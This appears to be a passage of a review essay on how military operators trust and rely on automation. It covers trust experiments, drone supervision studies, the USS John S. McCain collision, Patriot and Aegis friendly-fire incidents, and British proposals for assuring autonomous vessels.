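The forecast may have been more information than the students wanted. Twelve of the 15 who had it said the current status icons were useful, and none mentioned the forecast icons. But with groups of 15, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, and Boyce and colleagues say it is better treated as a pilot. The experiment also did not measure reliance, because the students had no advice to accept or reject.

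In later experiments, participants had to make decisions. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the University of Western Australia and Australia's defence science agency, asked 73 undergraduates in its first experiment to choose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 80% of the time. A simple display showed how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A fuller display added graphs of how the software had scored each vehicle, including the effect of conditions such as rain.

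If the software had overlooked the rain, the graph had no rain symbol. Students could catch the mistake by comparing the graph with the map, but they had to notice that the symbol was missing. In this study, the fuller display made decisions faster but no more accurate. When students could choose between displays, they picked the fuller one for 41% of missions, more often for those they found difficult, and their decisions were again no more accurate.

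Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled this study with their earlier ones and found that the fuller display improved accuracy, saved time, reduced perceived workload and raised trust. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports the same four benefits from a single experiment, although telling people how confident the software was did not improve accuracy. The pooled result deserves more weight than one disappointing experiment. However, some studies have found that fuller explanations make people agree with the software more often even when it is wrong.

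Explanation has a less consistent effect on trust. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an experiment with 193 people, more reliable software raised average trust from 2.30 to 3.14, but extra information did not affect trust. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, concludes that explanations consistently improve understanding but do not always raise trust. This is not a reason to omit explanations, because people who understand a bad system better should trust it less.

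What people learn beforehand may also affect whether they follow a system's advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of software that gave the correct turn 87.5% of the time. In an earlier experiment, students had followed similar software 71% of the time, accepting 89% of its recommendations to turn right, as the collision rules they had learned require, but only 63% of those to turn left. In the first new experiment, with 72 psychology undergraduates, the researchers made the software take the rules into account and told the students so. The students followed its recommendations more often, and the ships passed at safer distances.

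The explanation may not account for all of the improvement, because the software had changed too. Its advice now took the rules into account, so students had less reason to object to it. Norwegian ferry officers likewise trusted automation that behaved in line with good seamanship. In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues displayed the software's confidence next to its advice, but this did not help. Trust and compliance were only weakly related in both experiments, so a navy can't assume that a trust questionnaire will predict who will follow the advice.

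### Describing a machine in human terms

Michael Anderson, a doctoral student at the Naval Postgraduate School, wanted to know how people come to trust a machine they have not yet used. He began with informal interviews, which *Technology Trust* (Anderson and Mun, 2021) summarises. He spoke to a small group of serving personnel and veterans who had relied on equipment that could hurt them if it failed. Several had been seriously injured when it did. The interviewees wanted hands-on experience, and gave a machine's reputation within their team as much weight as their own experience of it. They preferred simple machines that did only what the mission needed.

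Getting hands-on experience with bomb-disposal equipment is slow and dangerous, so Anderson looked for a substitute. He had taught computer design for ten years by comparing a computer's parts to the human body, and he adapted the idea to describe a machine by its hardware, algorithms and links. The original plan was to score each of the three out of 100, for a total of 300, because Marines already knew that scale from their physical fitness test.

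The experiment probably took place in 2019, when Anderson had planned to collect the data. Its 62 participants read about a new Marine Corps bomb-disposal mission on a contested coast and about three machines: an underwater vehicle under direct control, a remote-controlled boat and an autonomous boat. Twenty-three participants received the vendor's information, 20 the human-body description and 19 operational information. They then rated each machine's usefulness, ease of use and risk, and their own intention to use it.

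The human-body description helped very little. According to the slides that present the results, also titled *Technology Trust* (Anderson and Mun), it raised two of four usefulness scores, and only for the remote-controlled boat. Anderson and Mun used the same lenient 10% significance threshold as Lushenko. They tested four usefulness scores for each of three machines, so about one of the twelve would pass by chance.

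Operational information raised acceptance compared with the vendor's information (p = 0.045) and the human-body description (p = 0.070). It also made people less worried about hardware failure, but not about failures of the algorithms or communication links. These results fit the interviews, and also the US Army questionnaires, in which soldiers wanted to know how often a weapon had failed on similar missions.

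In his dissertation, *Technology Trust*, Anderson (2021) goes further and concludes that trust can't develop in high-risk situations without operational information. This conclusion is too strong, because higher average scores in one group don't show that nobody in the other groups trusted the machines. He also concludes that the level of automation was not a factor. But the study used only one machine for each level, so participants could have disliked autonomy but liked the particular boat, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

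The results are also weaker evidence about bomb-disposal technicians than the mission suggests. Anderson used a convenience sample (whoever was available) and had planned to include civilian scientists as well as active-duty users. The slides do not report how many of the 62 participants had ever disposed of a bomb.

Calling a machine a teammate is another way to describe it in human terms. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports research done for the US Air Force from December 2015 to May 2019. In one experiment, 60 people played a game that trains US Navy personnel to defend ships against missiles. Some were told that their partner was a teammate, and others that it was a tool they could direct or ignore. Those told it was a teammate gave higher ratings on six of ten measures, including trust, whether the partner was a person or a machine, but they did not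 perform better.

In a follow-up, also with 60 people, setting goals and agreeing on roles before the game raised nine of the ten ratings more than playing a version of Tetris together did. Shaw concludes that a better social relationship with a machine can improve performance too. That may be so, but people who have agreed on roles may play better simply because they understand the job.

### Supervising four drones or eight

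Fighter pilots feared that an autonomous wingman would add to their workload, and simulations with several drones provide some support for this concern. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people used simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them water, food or medicine. Eleven had served in the military, and five had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators. They used four drones in some 12-minute missions and eight in others, where the area was almost twice as large.

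| | Four drones | Eight drones |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors found | 91% | 83% |
| Times the person dealt with each drone | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| The same, for all drones together | about 34 | about 43 |
| Deliveries by each drone | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Deliveries by all drones together | about 15 | about 16 |
| Workload (maximum 100) | 50.6 | 57.3 |

Doubling the fleet from four drones to eight increased deliveries by only about 8%. Participants were busier but gave each drone less attention, and on average they used only seven of the eight for deliveries. Their workload ratings rose less than might be expected, and the rise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). The comparison is partly unfair to the larger fleet because the number of survivors stayed at 20. They were harder to find in the larger area, and their number limited how many deliveries were needed.

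The drones' software also suggested routes, some good and some through smoke that could damage the drone. Participants opened 81% of the sets of suggestions before deciding. When they checked, they accepted 71% of the good suggestions and 26% of the bad ones. Most people were reasonably careful, but checking took time. Each route started from where the drone had been when the software calculated it, so if the operator took a while to decide, the drone had to fly back to that point. Hartzler and colleagues found no difference in trust between the two fleet sizes.

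Newer studies have tested larger fleets. In the user study for *FleetScape* (2026), pilots supervised 5, 10 and then 15 drones on a mixed-reality map. Their scores for noticing how the mission was going rose from 0.65 to 0.74 and then 0.80, possibly because they were getting used to the task. Other measures of their awareness were mixed, and when pilots rated their workload higher, they tended to rate their awareness lower. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person was able to supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

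A supervisor also has to remember which machines are unreliable. Shaw gave 161 students four simulated drones that identified vehicles as friendly or enemy. For half the students, one drone was right only 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Students who didn't know this trusted all four about equally, so the unreliable drone lowered trust in the good ones. Students who knew each drone's accuracy and received feedback trusted the unreliable drone less than the others, but this hardly improved their decisions.

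### Forty dollars at stake

Shaw gave 30 people $50 each and told them they would lose part of it if they scored too low in a seven-minute air-defence game. Half stood to lose $10 and half $40. Each person defended one zone with four drones while an autonomous partner defended another with four of its own. Shaw does not describe the participants as service members.

People with more to lose intervened more often in their partner's zone. They let fewer enemies through but did not score significantly higher. Shaw concludes that high stakes can make operators rely too little on automation and overload themselves.

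Whether they relied on it too little depends on how good the partner was, as the scoring rules show. A player gained 50 points if the partner destroyed a major enemy in its own zone but only 30 for destroying it there personally, and lost 30 if it got through. If the partner would succeed with probability q, leaving the enemy to the partner was worth

50q − 30(1 − q) = 80q − 30

on average. That is less than the 30 points for stepping in whenever q is below 0.75. The rules for lesser enemies give the same threshold. This assumes that the player never missed and had nothing more urgent to do. More enemies got through in the partner's zone than in the players' own, so at least some of the interventions may have been sensible.

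Tatasciore and colleagues offered students a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars and reduced it more for mistakes on missions labelled high-risk. The students were no more likely to open the fuller explanation for those missions. Losing a bonus is far less serious than losing a ship, so this result is not a good predictor of what a frigate's crew would do.

### When automation saves work

Automation lowers workload when checking its output and correcting its mistakes takes less effort than doing the job by hand. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to plan a drone's route by hand, and software plans it correctly 80% of the time. If each check takes 10 seconds, the average time with the software is 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 seconds, which saves six. If each check takes 18 seconds, the average is 22 seconds, which is slower than planning by hand. Better displays can shorten the check. In the experiment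 with 193 people, more information cut the time for correct decisions from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and lowered the workload rating from 57.6 to 53.0.

These burdens multiply when an operator supervises several vehicles. A drone that needs its operator's approval for every turn can easily create more work than one that flies an agreed route and reports only problems. But with the second drone, the operator must watch for problems it fails to report, and that kind of monitoring is more tiring.

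The same calculation applies to the mine detector. At 30 seconds per object, an operator would need 8 hours and 20 minutes to examine all 1,000 objects. Examining only the marked objects would take 54 minutes for 108 alarms, or 1 hour and 44 minutes for the 207 alarms at the higher false-alarm rate. Even with twice as many false alarms, the software would save most of the operator's time. But one of the ten mines is among the unmarked objects, and if the navy orders the operator to examine those too, the software saves no time.

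## Exercises and accident investigations

The students who tried out mine detectors and simulated drones could accept a machine's advice or reject it. Soldiers in a field exercise can also leave the automation off and do the job themselves. A US Army platoon often did so while testing armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020.

### Live fire at Fort Carson

Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, followed 12 soldiers from the platoon. Eight formed four crews, each with an operator and a gunner, who controlled a robotic vehicle from inside a modified armoured one. The other four operated the armoured vehicles. All 12 practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles before the live firing.

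Evaluators scored each crew on how quickly it dealt with its targets, and a crew needed 70 points out of 100 to qualify. The published scores cover seven engagements per crew. Two crews qualified in all seven, and another qualified in six. The least experienced crew qualified in only three because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

The crews had a low opinion of the machines they had done this with.

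| | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in cameras and similar systems (0 to 100) | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| The robot is intelligent (1 to 7) | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| The robot is safe (1 to 7) | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| The robot is trustworthy (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| The robot's autonomous capability (1 to 7) | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Every rating of the robot is below the neutral score of 4. The averages and spreads are consistent with seven answers from operators and six from gunners. If those counts are right, ten of the 13 answers about autonomous capability gave the lowest possible score. Some soldiers would also have had to answer more than once, because the four crews had only eight members.

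Brewer and colleagues found that soldiers did many tasks manually and were slow to use the technology, even after substantial training. The researchers don't give the number of tasks or the hours of training, so it is hard to say how much automation the soldiers turned down.

They attribute this to the technology being new to the soldiers and early in development. The second reason has good support. The vehicle displays had faults, many features were unfinished, and soldiers said in discussions after the exercise that they were unsure the systems were reliable or safe. When something failed, the system may not have shown them why.

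Operators may also have driven by hand to go faster, since the robot had a safety speed limit in autonomous mode and the evaluators were timing the crews. Even an operator who trusted the software completely might have switched it off to score better. The trial didn't record why operators took control on each occasion, so the results can't separate this motive from distrust. A second trial with a finished vehicle and no speed limit would show whether soldiers used the automation more under those conditions. F-16 pilots' trust in Auto GCAS grew with experience, but that system had already passed its flight tests when the squadrons received it.

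The gunners gave the autonomous driving a poor score although they had never used it, and Brewer and colleagues suspect that the operators had influenced them. Questionnaire answers from two members of the same crew may therefore not be fully independent.

The researchers also transcribed four gunnery runs and counted words about perception, such as "look" and "heard". These made up 6–8% of the talk in most runs but about 4% in the run with the lowest score. The measure is interesting because it requires nothing extra from the crew, but four runs are too few to show whether talking about targets helps a crew find them or whether crews that find more targets have more to talk about.

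### Following soldiers with cameras

The Army's Armaments Center gave soldiers questionnaires about lethal autonomous weapons and also sent researchers to watch soldiers use some of these weapons. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report data they collected from 114 soldiers at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top war game | 13 | Planned attacks with robots projected for 2030 and 2040 |
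| Demonstration | 10 | Watched four types of drone and handled the equipment |
| Virtual exercise | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a simulated four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Operated several companies' systems over three weeks with simulated munitions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Took part in platoon exercises with a four-legged robot and planning software |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or trained with an armed four-legged robot (6) |

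At most 65 of the 114 people took part in an exercise with real equipment. The rest imagined or watched one, or used a simulation, so an average across all 114 would mix opinions formed in different ways.

The researchers wanted a questionnaire about trust in weapons because the existing ones were written for automation in general and tested mostly on civilians. They started with questions comparing an AI with a "battle buddy" at jobs such as providing covering fire or protecting a flank. They then ran a factor analysis, which identifies groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If a questionnaire measures trust, the questions about trust should form a sensible group.

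These questions formed four groups. Three covered following the mission plan and working properly, negligence and danger, and how the machine compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because questions that expressed trust counted negatively towards it. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked about two things at once. A hypothetical item such as "the robot is accurate and obeys orders" would be hard to answer for a soldier who thinks the robot is accurate but disobedient.

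The questionnaire is best treated as a draft. The data for this analysis came from 67 soldiers at three events, which is a small sample for a factor analysis, and soldiers at two of those events answered more than once.

The recordings may be more valuable. Researchers stayed with soldiers for a month, from before their training on new equipment until after the exercises. They clipped body cameras to operators and attached audio recorders to the uniforms or packs of operators and commanders. In 2025 they were still analysing the recordings and had no findings to report. If they count how often each operator overrides or abandons a drone, they could compare that with the same operator's answers on trust, which few military studies have been able to do.

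The live-fire event shows how much an unreliable prototype can hinder such research. The plan was for three groups of soldiers to use the drone with different levels of success, a good design for testing how failures affect trust. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers using it managed to set its sights and finish a round of practice. Low trust would have been justified here, but a buyer could learn little from it about the version that eventually enters service.

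### Uncrewed boats that are often out of order

Reliability is also a problem for minehunting crews. Some US Littoral Combat Ships carry an uncrewed boat that tows equipment to set off mines with sound and electromagnetic fields. In 2022, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that this system was available only 29% of the time. It repeated the figure in its 2025 report and called the system "not operationally suitable", according to Military Times' *The US has counter mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026). A Navy official told Defense Daily, in *Navy Has Fixed UISS Reliability Issues In DOT&E Report*, that the Navy had dealt with reliability problems in the boat's design, though it isn't clear whether it did so before or after the 2022 result.

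If each uncrewed boat is ready 29% of the time and the boats break down independently, a ship with two would have at least one ready only about half the time. Its crew will plan to work without them. Anyone who later counted the hours of use would find very few and might conclude that the sailors disliked the boats.

DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* reports that the Navy's secretary nevertheless certified littoral combat ships and their minehunting equipment in June 2025 as replacements for the older minehunters and helicopters in the Middle East. The Navy conducted no operational tests of that combination in fiscal 2025, and DOT&E's report for the previous year records none in fiscal 2024. Those two years therefore provided no operational test evidence of how crews worked with the equipment.

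Britain's trials are at an earlier stage. The Royal Navy has launched and recovered a Kraken drone boat from a warship for the first time, using an inflatable cradle that could make the job easier and safer for sailors, according to Forces News' *Royal Navy puts Kraken drone boat through first warship launch*. The sailors who handle the boat on deck judge different things from the operator who directs it afterwards. A trial could easily record both by timing each recovery and noting each time somebody took manual control.

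### A captain who distrusted his bridge

In 2016 the destroyer USS John S. McCain received a new navigation system with touch screens for steering and speed. The Navy wanted it partly because it let as few as three sailors run the bridge. In an investigation for ProPublica, Miller, Rose and colleagues report that the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, came to distrust the system. In the first three weeks of August 2017 it raised 63 alerts, about three a day, and most were false alarms about the steering.

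In the system's computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering passed from one to the other. In its backup manual mode, a station could take the steering without anyone else's agreement, so that sailors elsewhere could save the ship if an attack destroyed the bridge. Sanchez preferred the backup mode in crowded water because it gave him more direct control, but he did not know that it also removed a safeguard. The manual on board was three years out of date.

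The collision happened near Singapore on 21 August 2017:

1. At about 4:35 a.m. the system raised another false alarm, and Sanchez ordered the backup mode.
2. Some 45 minutes later he saw that the helmsman was struggling to handle both steering and speed. He told a second sailor to take over the speed at the next station, the lee helm.
3. During the transfer, somebody unintentionally moved the steering to the lee helm as well. The helmsman turned the wheel, the ship didn't respond, and he called out that he had lost steering. His screen did name the station in control, but in small green text.
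4. The throttles for the two propellers had become unlinked. When the second sailor reduced speed, only the left propeller slowed, and the ship swung left.
5. The crew tried to pass the steering to a station at the stern. Many of them believed that the red emergency button sent control there. In fact it brought control to the station where someone pressed it, so a sailor on the bridge took the steering back by mistake.
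6. Three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call, the destroyer and the tanker Alnic MC collided. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no malfunction in the steering. PassageMaker reproduces the board's 27 findings, one of which is that the touch-screen design made the operators' errors more likely. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and the training did not ensure that sailors could do it. The sailors were also acutely fatigued. If someone had pressed the emergency button at the main console when the steering seemed to fail, the crew would probably have avoided the tanker.

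NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to the poor training and procedures. The chief petty officer who trained the crew had received at most an hour of instruction. The helmsman had steered the ship alone six times, and told Miller and colleagues that he had "no clue" what many of the functions did. The Navy's spokesman still maintained that the navigation system had not played a major role, and blamed complacency and disregard for the rules of the watch.

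Sanchez's distrust was reasonable given the alarms, but he wrongly assumed that the alternative was safer. Neither the manual nor his training would have corrected that assumption. Calibrated trust is usually described as knowing how good the automation is, but on this bridge it also required knowing what the ship would do with some of the automation off.

The NTSB told the Navy to keep these destroyers in the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. Doing so restores the safeguard but requires captains to rely on functions that Sanchez and two other captains considered too complex for busy waters. Unless the false alarms become much rarer, some captains will be tempted to switch back.

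One collision can't show how dangerous the backup mode was in general. Destroyers had sailed with versions of this system since 2011 without a major accident, and nobody has published how many hours they spent in each mode.

### Back to levers

After the accident, the Navy asked its crews about the controls. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding, called the answers "really eye-opening". USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reported that crews most often asked for throttles they could use. The bridge design had no detailed specification, so shipbuilders had a large say in it, and Galinis said the result was "overly complex".

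USNI News reports that the fleet "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls but does not give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. The crews also knew that ten sailors had died on a ship with touch screens, which could have turned them against the screens. The survey would be weak evidence by itself, but the NTSB had reached a similar view from the accident, because the sailor could not feel through the touch screen that the throttles were unlinked and set differently.

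Physical levers fix that fault directly. A Navy spokeswoman explained in Schogol (2019), *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*, that anybody on the bridge can see if one lever is further forward than the other, and that a lock can hold the two together. The levers would not have prevented the first error, the accidental transfer of steering. To address that error, the Navy issued new instructions, and captains must now certify that their crews can transfer control between stations.

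The Navy planned to fit the first set in the summer of 2020 and to convert 32 existing destroyers over about seven years. Royal Navy sailors had similarly complained that systems arrived unfit for the job because nobody consulted them early enough. The American crews had used the touch screens for years before anyone asked their opinion, and acting on their answer meant refitting ships that the Navy had only recently modernised.

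### Patriot and the habit of saying yes

Sanchez relied too little on an automated safeguard. The Army's Patriot missile batteries had the opposite problem in Iraq in 2003. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe four ways to use it:

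- With manual identification, an operator decides whether a radar contact is friendly, unknown or hostile.
- With automatic identification, the software decides this from the contact's position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an identification signal.
- In semi-automatic engagement, the software also ranks the threats, and the operator orders the launch.
- In automatic engagement, the system fires at anything that meets set conditions unless a person stops it.

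Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. A missile approaching at 1,500 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in 20 seconds. A jet at 250 metres per second takes two minutes to cover the same distance, which is long enough for an operator to make a radio call. A habit of automatic engagement that suits missiles can therefore be deadly when a jet is approaching.

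Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents that year. In one, friendly forces attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the launch. Removing the automatic mode would therefore not have been enough, because an operator who always approves the software's choice only adds a short delay.

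Kahn and colleagues trace this habit to the organisation. Training relied on rote drills more than on judgement, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. According to research they cite, crews had learned to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". A 2005 Defense Science Board review also criticised the displays, the software and the Army's preference for automatic operation.

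That habit was worse because threats were rare. As with the mine detector, even accurate software raises many false alarms when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber real targets. But in peacetime drills, every target on the screen may be an enemy, so an operator could approve all of them and get a perfect score.

Investigators also see only the errors that nobody caught. If Patriot crews had overruled 18 of 20 wrong identifications, the remaining two would make it look as if crews never question the system. The evidence on training and doctrine makes over-reliance a convincing explanation for these shootings, but it doesn't show how often crews accepted wrong identifications.

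### The same kind of machine on a ship

The Navy's Aegis system can do nearly everything that Patriot can, including firing without a human order. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to show that services can treat similar technology very differently.

| | Patriot, US Army | Aegis, US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred approach | Automatic engagement by default | Decisions by sailors |
| Identifying a contact | Largely left to the software | Several qualified sailors, who can do it manually even in an autonomous mode |
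| Training | Rote drills | Warnings that identification equipment may fail |
| Well-known error | Approving a wrong identification (2003) | Missing a correct one (1988) |

In the Navy's case, the cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a bias against automation, but they also write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The crew may have misread the display rather than distrusted it, so more trust in Aegis would not necessarily have saved the airliner.

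The Navy manual that warns of faulty identification equipment is from 1991, three years after the shooting, so it can't show what the Vincennes' crew had learned. The Patriot guidance on automatic operation doesn't have this problem, because it came out the year before the incidents.

The comparison is persuasive evidence that doctrine and training shape reliance, because the two services gave crews very different instructions for very similar machines. It can't show which service's approach is safer without data on how many contacts each system handled and how often crews corrected it. Army batteries and Navy ships also face different threats and have different numbers of people on watch.

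Both systems follow fixed rules, so engineers can later trace why either one labelled an aircraft as it did. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that machine-learning systems are less predictable in conditions unlike their training data. Instructors can teach Patriot crews about known weaknesses, but crews of newer systems may encounter weaknesses that engineers have not yet found.

A recent accident casts some doubt on the idea that the Navy trains its crews to be sceptical. In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, whose two aviators ejected and survived, and narrowly missed a second. The ship's crew had mistaken the returning fighters for enemy missiles. The data link and the identification system had been failing for weeks, and the investigation partly blamed a "false belief" that they were working, according to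 Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The Gettysburg crew's mistake looks more like the Patriot crews' than the Vincennes'. The 1991 manual contains the warning that could have helped, but it also has a rule that sailors should assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the right identification signal doesn't come. If the ship's own identification equipment is broken, sailors following that rule when time is short would treat every friendly aircraft as an enemy. Nobody has shown that the Gettysburg's crew were following it.

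The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people who speak up when they think a decision is wrong. The Gettysburg had spent nearly 60% of its time under way apart from the carrier. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch had also just changed and that the new operators did not know the identification system had malfunctioned. The previous watch could have told them, and without that information they could hardly have judged how much to trust the system.

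## Organisational studies of responsibility, training and careers

Operators, like the watch on the Gettysburg, depend on what other people do. An officer has to accept the risk of using a system, somebody has to train the crew, and the work has to offer a career. Research on these matters contains much less data than the surveys and experiments do. Much of it is the well-informed but fallible judgement of people who have served.

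### Who accepts the risk

The British armed forces make named people, called duty holders, accountable for certain dangerous activities. The arrangement followed the Haddon-Cave report of 2009 on the loss of a Nimrod aircraft and the 14 people aboard. Under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5*, duty holding should apply where there is a credible and reasonably foreseeable risk to life and other legal arrangements seem inadequate. Each of the ministry's main areas, such as the armed forces, decides which of its activities qualify, according to *JSP 815 Annex E* (2026).

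Peter Spayne, then a Royal Navy warrant officer who worked on mine disposal, examined whether this arrangement suits AI. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a conference paper of 2024, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues describe how the navy approves conventional equipment:

1. An equipment authority sets out in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, why the machine is "safe to operate". The Naval Authority then certifies it.
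2. A training authority prepares people to "operate safely".
3. The commanding officer combines the two in one ship or unit and makes sure that the crew follows its training and the rules.
4. If the navy needs to depart from civilian safety rules for military gain, a duty holder decides whether to accept the risk. Commanding officers can accept minor risks, but more serious ones go to more senior people.

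In Britain, one certificate shows that a car is roadworthy and a separate licence shows that its driver is competent. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to a handgun. The army certifies the gun and trains the soldier to judge when to fire. If AI inside the gun makes that judgement, neither the soldier's training nor the certificate for the barrel and trigger covers it.

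Spayne and colleagues contrast an automated fire alarm with a hypothetical AI that runs a whole ship. The usual inspection works for an alarm with one heat sensor and one smoke sensor, because an inspector can check its response to all four combinations of readings. The AI uses data on the crew's locations, the fuel tanks and the enemy's actions, then seals a burning compartment with engineers inside and floods it with gas, killing them to save the ship. Even 30 yes-or-no inputs would produce more than a billion combinations to check, and real sensors have far more than two possible readings. A human chief engineer might have made the same choice, but the navy would have trained and examined that engineer. Its training authorities have no comparable way to examine the data used to train software.

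Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third kind of approval, "safe to operate itself safely". It would cover the training data, the environment in which the system works and the system's behaviour in service. A new system would get interim approval first and full approval only after a long record of safe operation, and the navy could withdraw approval at any time.

Building that record could take years. A vessel that had a serious failure on one voyage in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of completing 298 voyages without one. A duty holder would therefore need roughly 300 voyages without a serious failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 100. Six vessels making ten voyages a year each would take five years to complete them. If the software changed in the third year, the earlier voyages would be weaker evidence about the new version.

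The research includes 20 interviews with people from the ministry and industry. Most of them confused automated systems with autonomous ones, even though they knew weapons such as the Phalanx gun in detail. All of them thought an operator should be able to turn autonomy up or down. These interview data come from a small group, and the researchers sorted the responses by their own definition of autonomy. The argument that existing assurance doesn't fit AI is based on an analysis of the rules, and the interviews don't test whether the proposed approval would work. Cranfield University's *Safe to operate itself safely* describes workshops to test it.

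The analysis is persuasive for software that learns and makes its own choices, but less so for a small boat that follows fixed collision rules while someone watches from shore. The existing system could probably handle such a boat. Spayne has a stake in the subject. The navy funded his tuition, and he has since founded a consultancy on AI and autonomy, according to Defence IQ's *Peter Spayne*. But the conference paper does not promote autonomy. It advises using it sparingly and calls buying it for widespread use "unviable at this time".

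An officer might have to approve an uncrewed vessel's first voyage through the English Channel when the hull and engines are certified and the people ashore are trained to take control, but nobody qualified has checked the software's choices. The officer may have seen the vessel perform well and may personally trust it, yet still refuse to accept the risk to the crews of other ships. A questionnaire about trust would miss the reason for that refusal, and a demonstration meant to raise the officer's trust wouldn't remove it.

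More flexible rules might help with trials. In October 2025 a defence minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that the Defence Maritime Regulator was preparing options for consideration by April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Navy*, 2025). Prest suggests deciding whose decisions the computer takes over, such as those of a boat's coxswain. A duty holder would then at least know what kind of judgement needs testing.

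In *The Royal Navy's future Large Uncrewed Surface Vessels and the cultural obstacles to autonomy* (2026), Matthew Bell, an officer in the Royal Australian Navy, discusses who takes the blame when a vessel runs aground. A frigate captain's career is effectively over after a grounding, even if the captain was asleep at the time. With an uncrewed vessel, the fault could lie with the remote operator, a software engineer or the commander who gave the order. Bell expects commanders to keep such vessels to safe, minor tasks until the navy can say "who goes to Court Martial". This is his professional judgement. He cites no survey of commanders and writes only that their fear is "likely", but the incentive he describes is real, because a captain could lose a career over one failure and gain very little from many uneventful voyages.

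### What operators need to learn

The sailors on the USS John S. McCain did not know how to transfer steering control between stations. Training for uncrewed systems has to cover this kind of knowledge and more. *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (Anania, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020), from the US Navy's research centre for aviation training in Orlando, sets out what people would need in order to work with uncrewed aircraft. The examples in the table's last column are invented.

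| Type | What the person needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of procedures | To apply the right rules and steps | Following the drill when the radio link fails |
| Knowledge of relationships | To understand the system, the team and the surroundings | Knowing what the drone does by itself without a link |
| Problem-solving | To plan decisions in advance and trace faults | Working out whether a strange turn came from a bad sensor |
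| Perceptual skill | To recognise patterns outside safe limits | Noticing that fuel is falling too fast |
| Attitudes | To have calibrated trust and be willing to work as a team | Asking a colleague about a doubtful identification |

Anania and colleagues drew the list of training needs from earlier research and accidents, and grouped them under communication, trust and the balance of workload. They tested no trainees, so the list is a reasoned proposal and does not show which need deserves the most time.

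Communication changes the most. People who train together learn each other's jobs and can often predict what a colleague will do. Anania and colleagues doubted that the machines of 2020 could share this understanding. Operators would instead have to learn where the system displays its current mode and planned actions, and they would need further training as its abilities changed. The general point holds up well, but the paper's remarks about inaccurate speech recognition do not describe current software well.

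Training also depends on decisions that instructors can't make. Anania and colleagues note that armed forces often develop uncrewed systems before fully understanding how they will use them. An instructor can't teach the drill for a lost link if nobody has decided whether the drone should circle, return or continue.

Since then, navies have begun to treat the work as a specialism. In 2024 the US Navy created an enlisted occupation, robotics warfare specialist, for sailors who operate and maintain uncrewed systems. The Royal Navy (2026) reported that in July 2026 Britain opened an Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon, where sailors and marines demonstrated their equipment. These steps suggest commitment, but they don't yet show whether the people who take up this work do it well.

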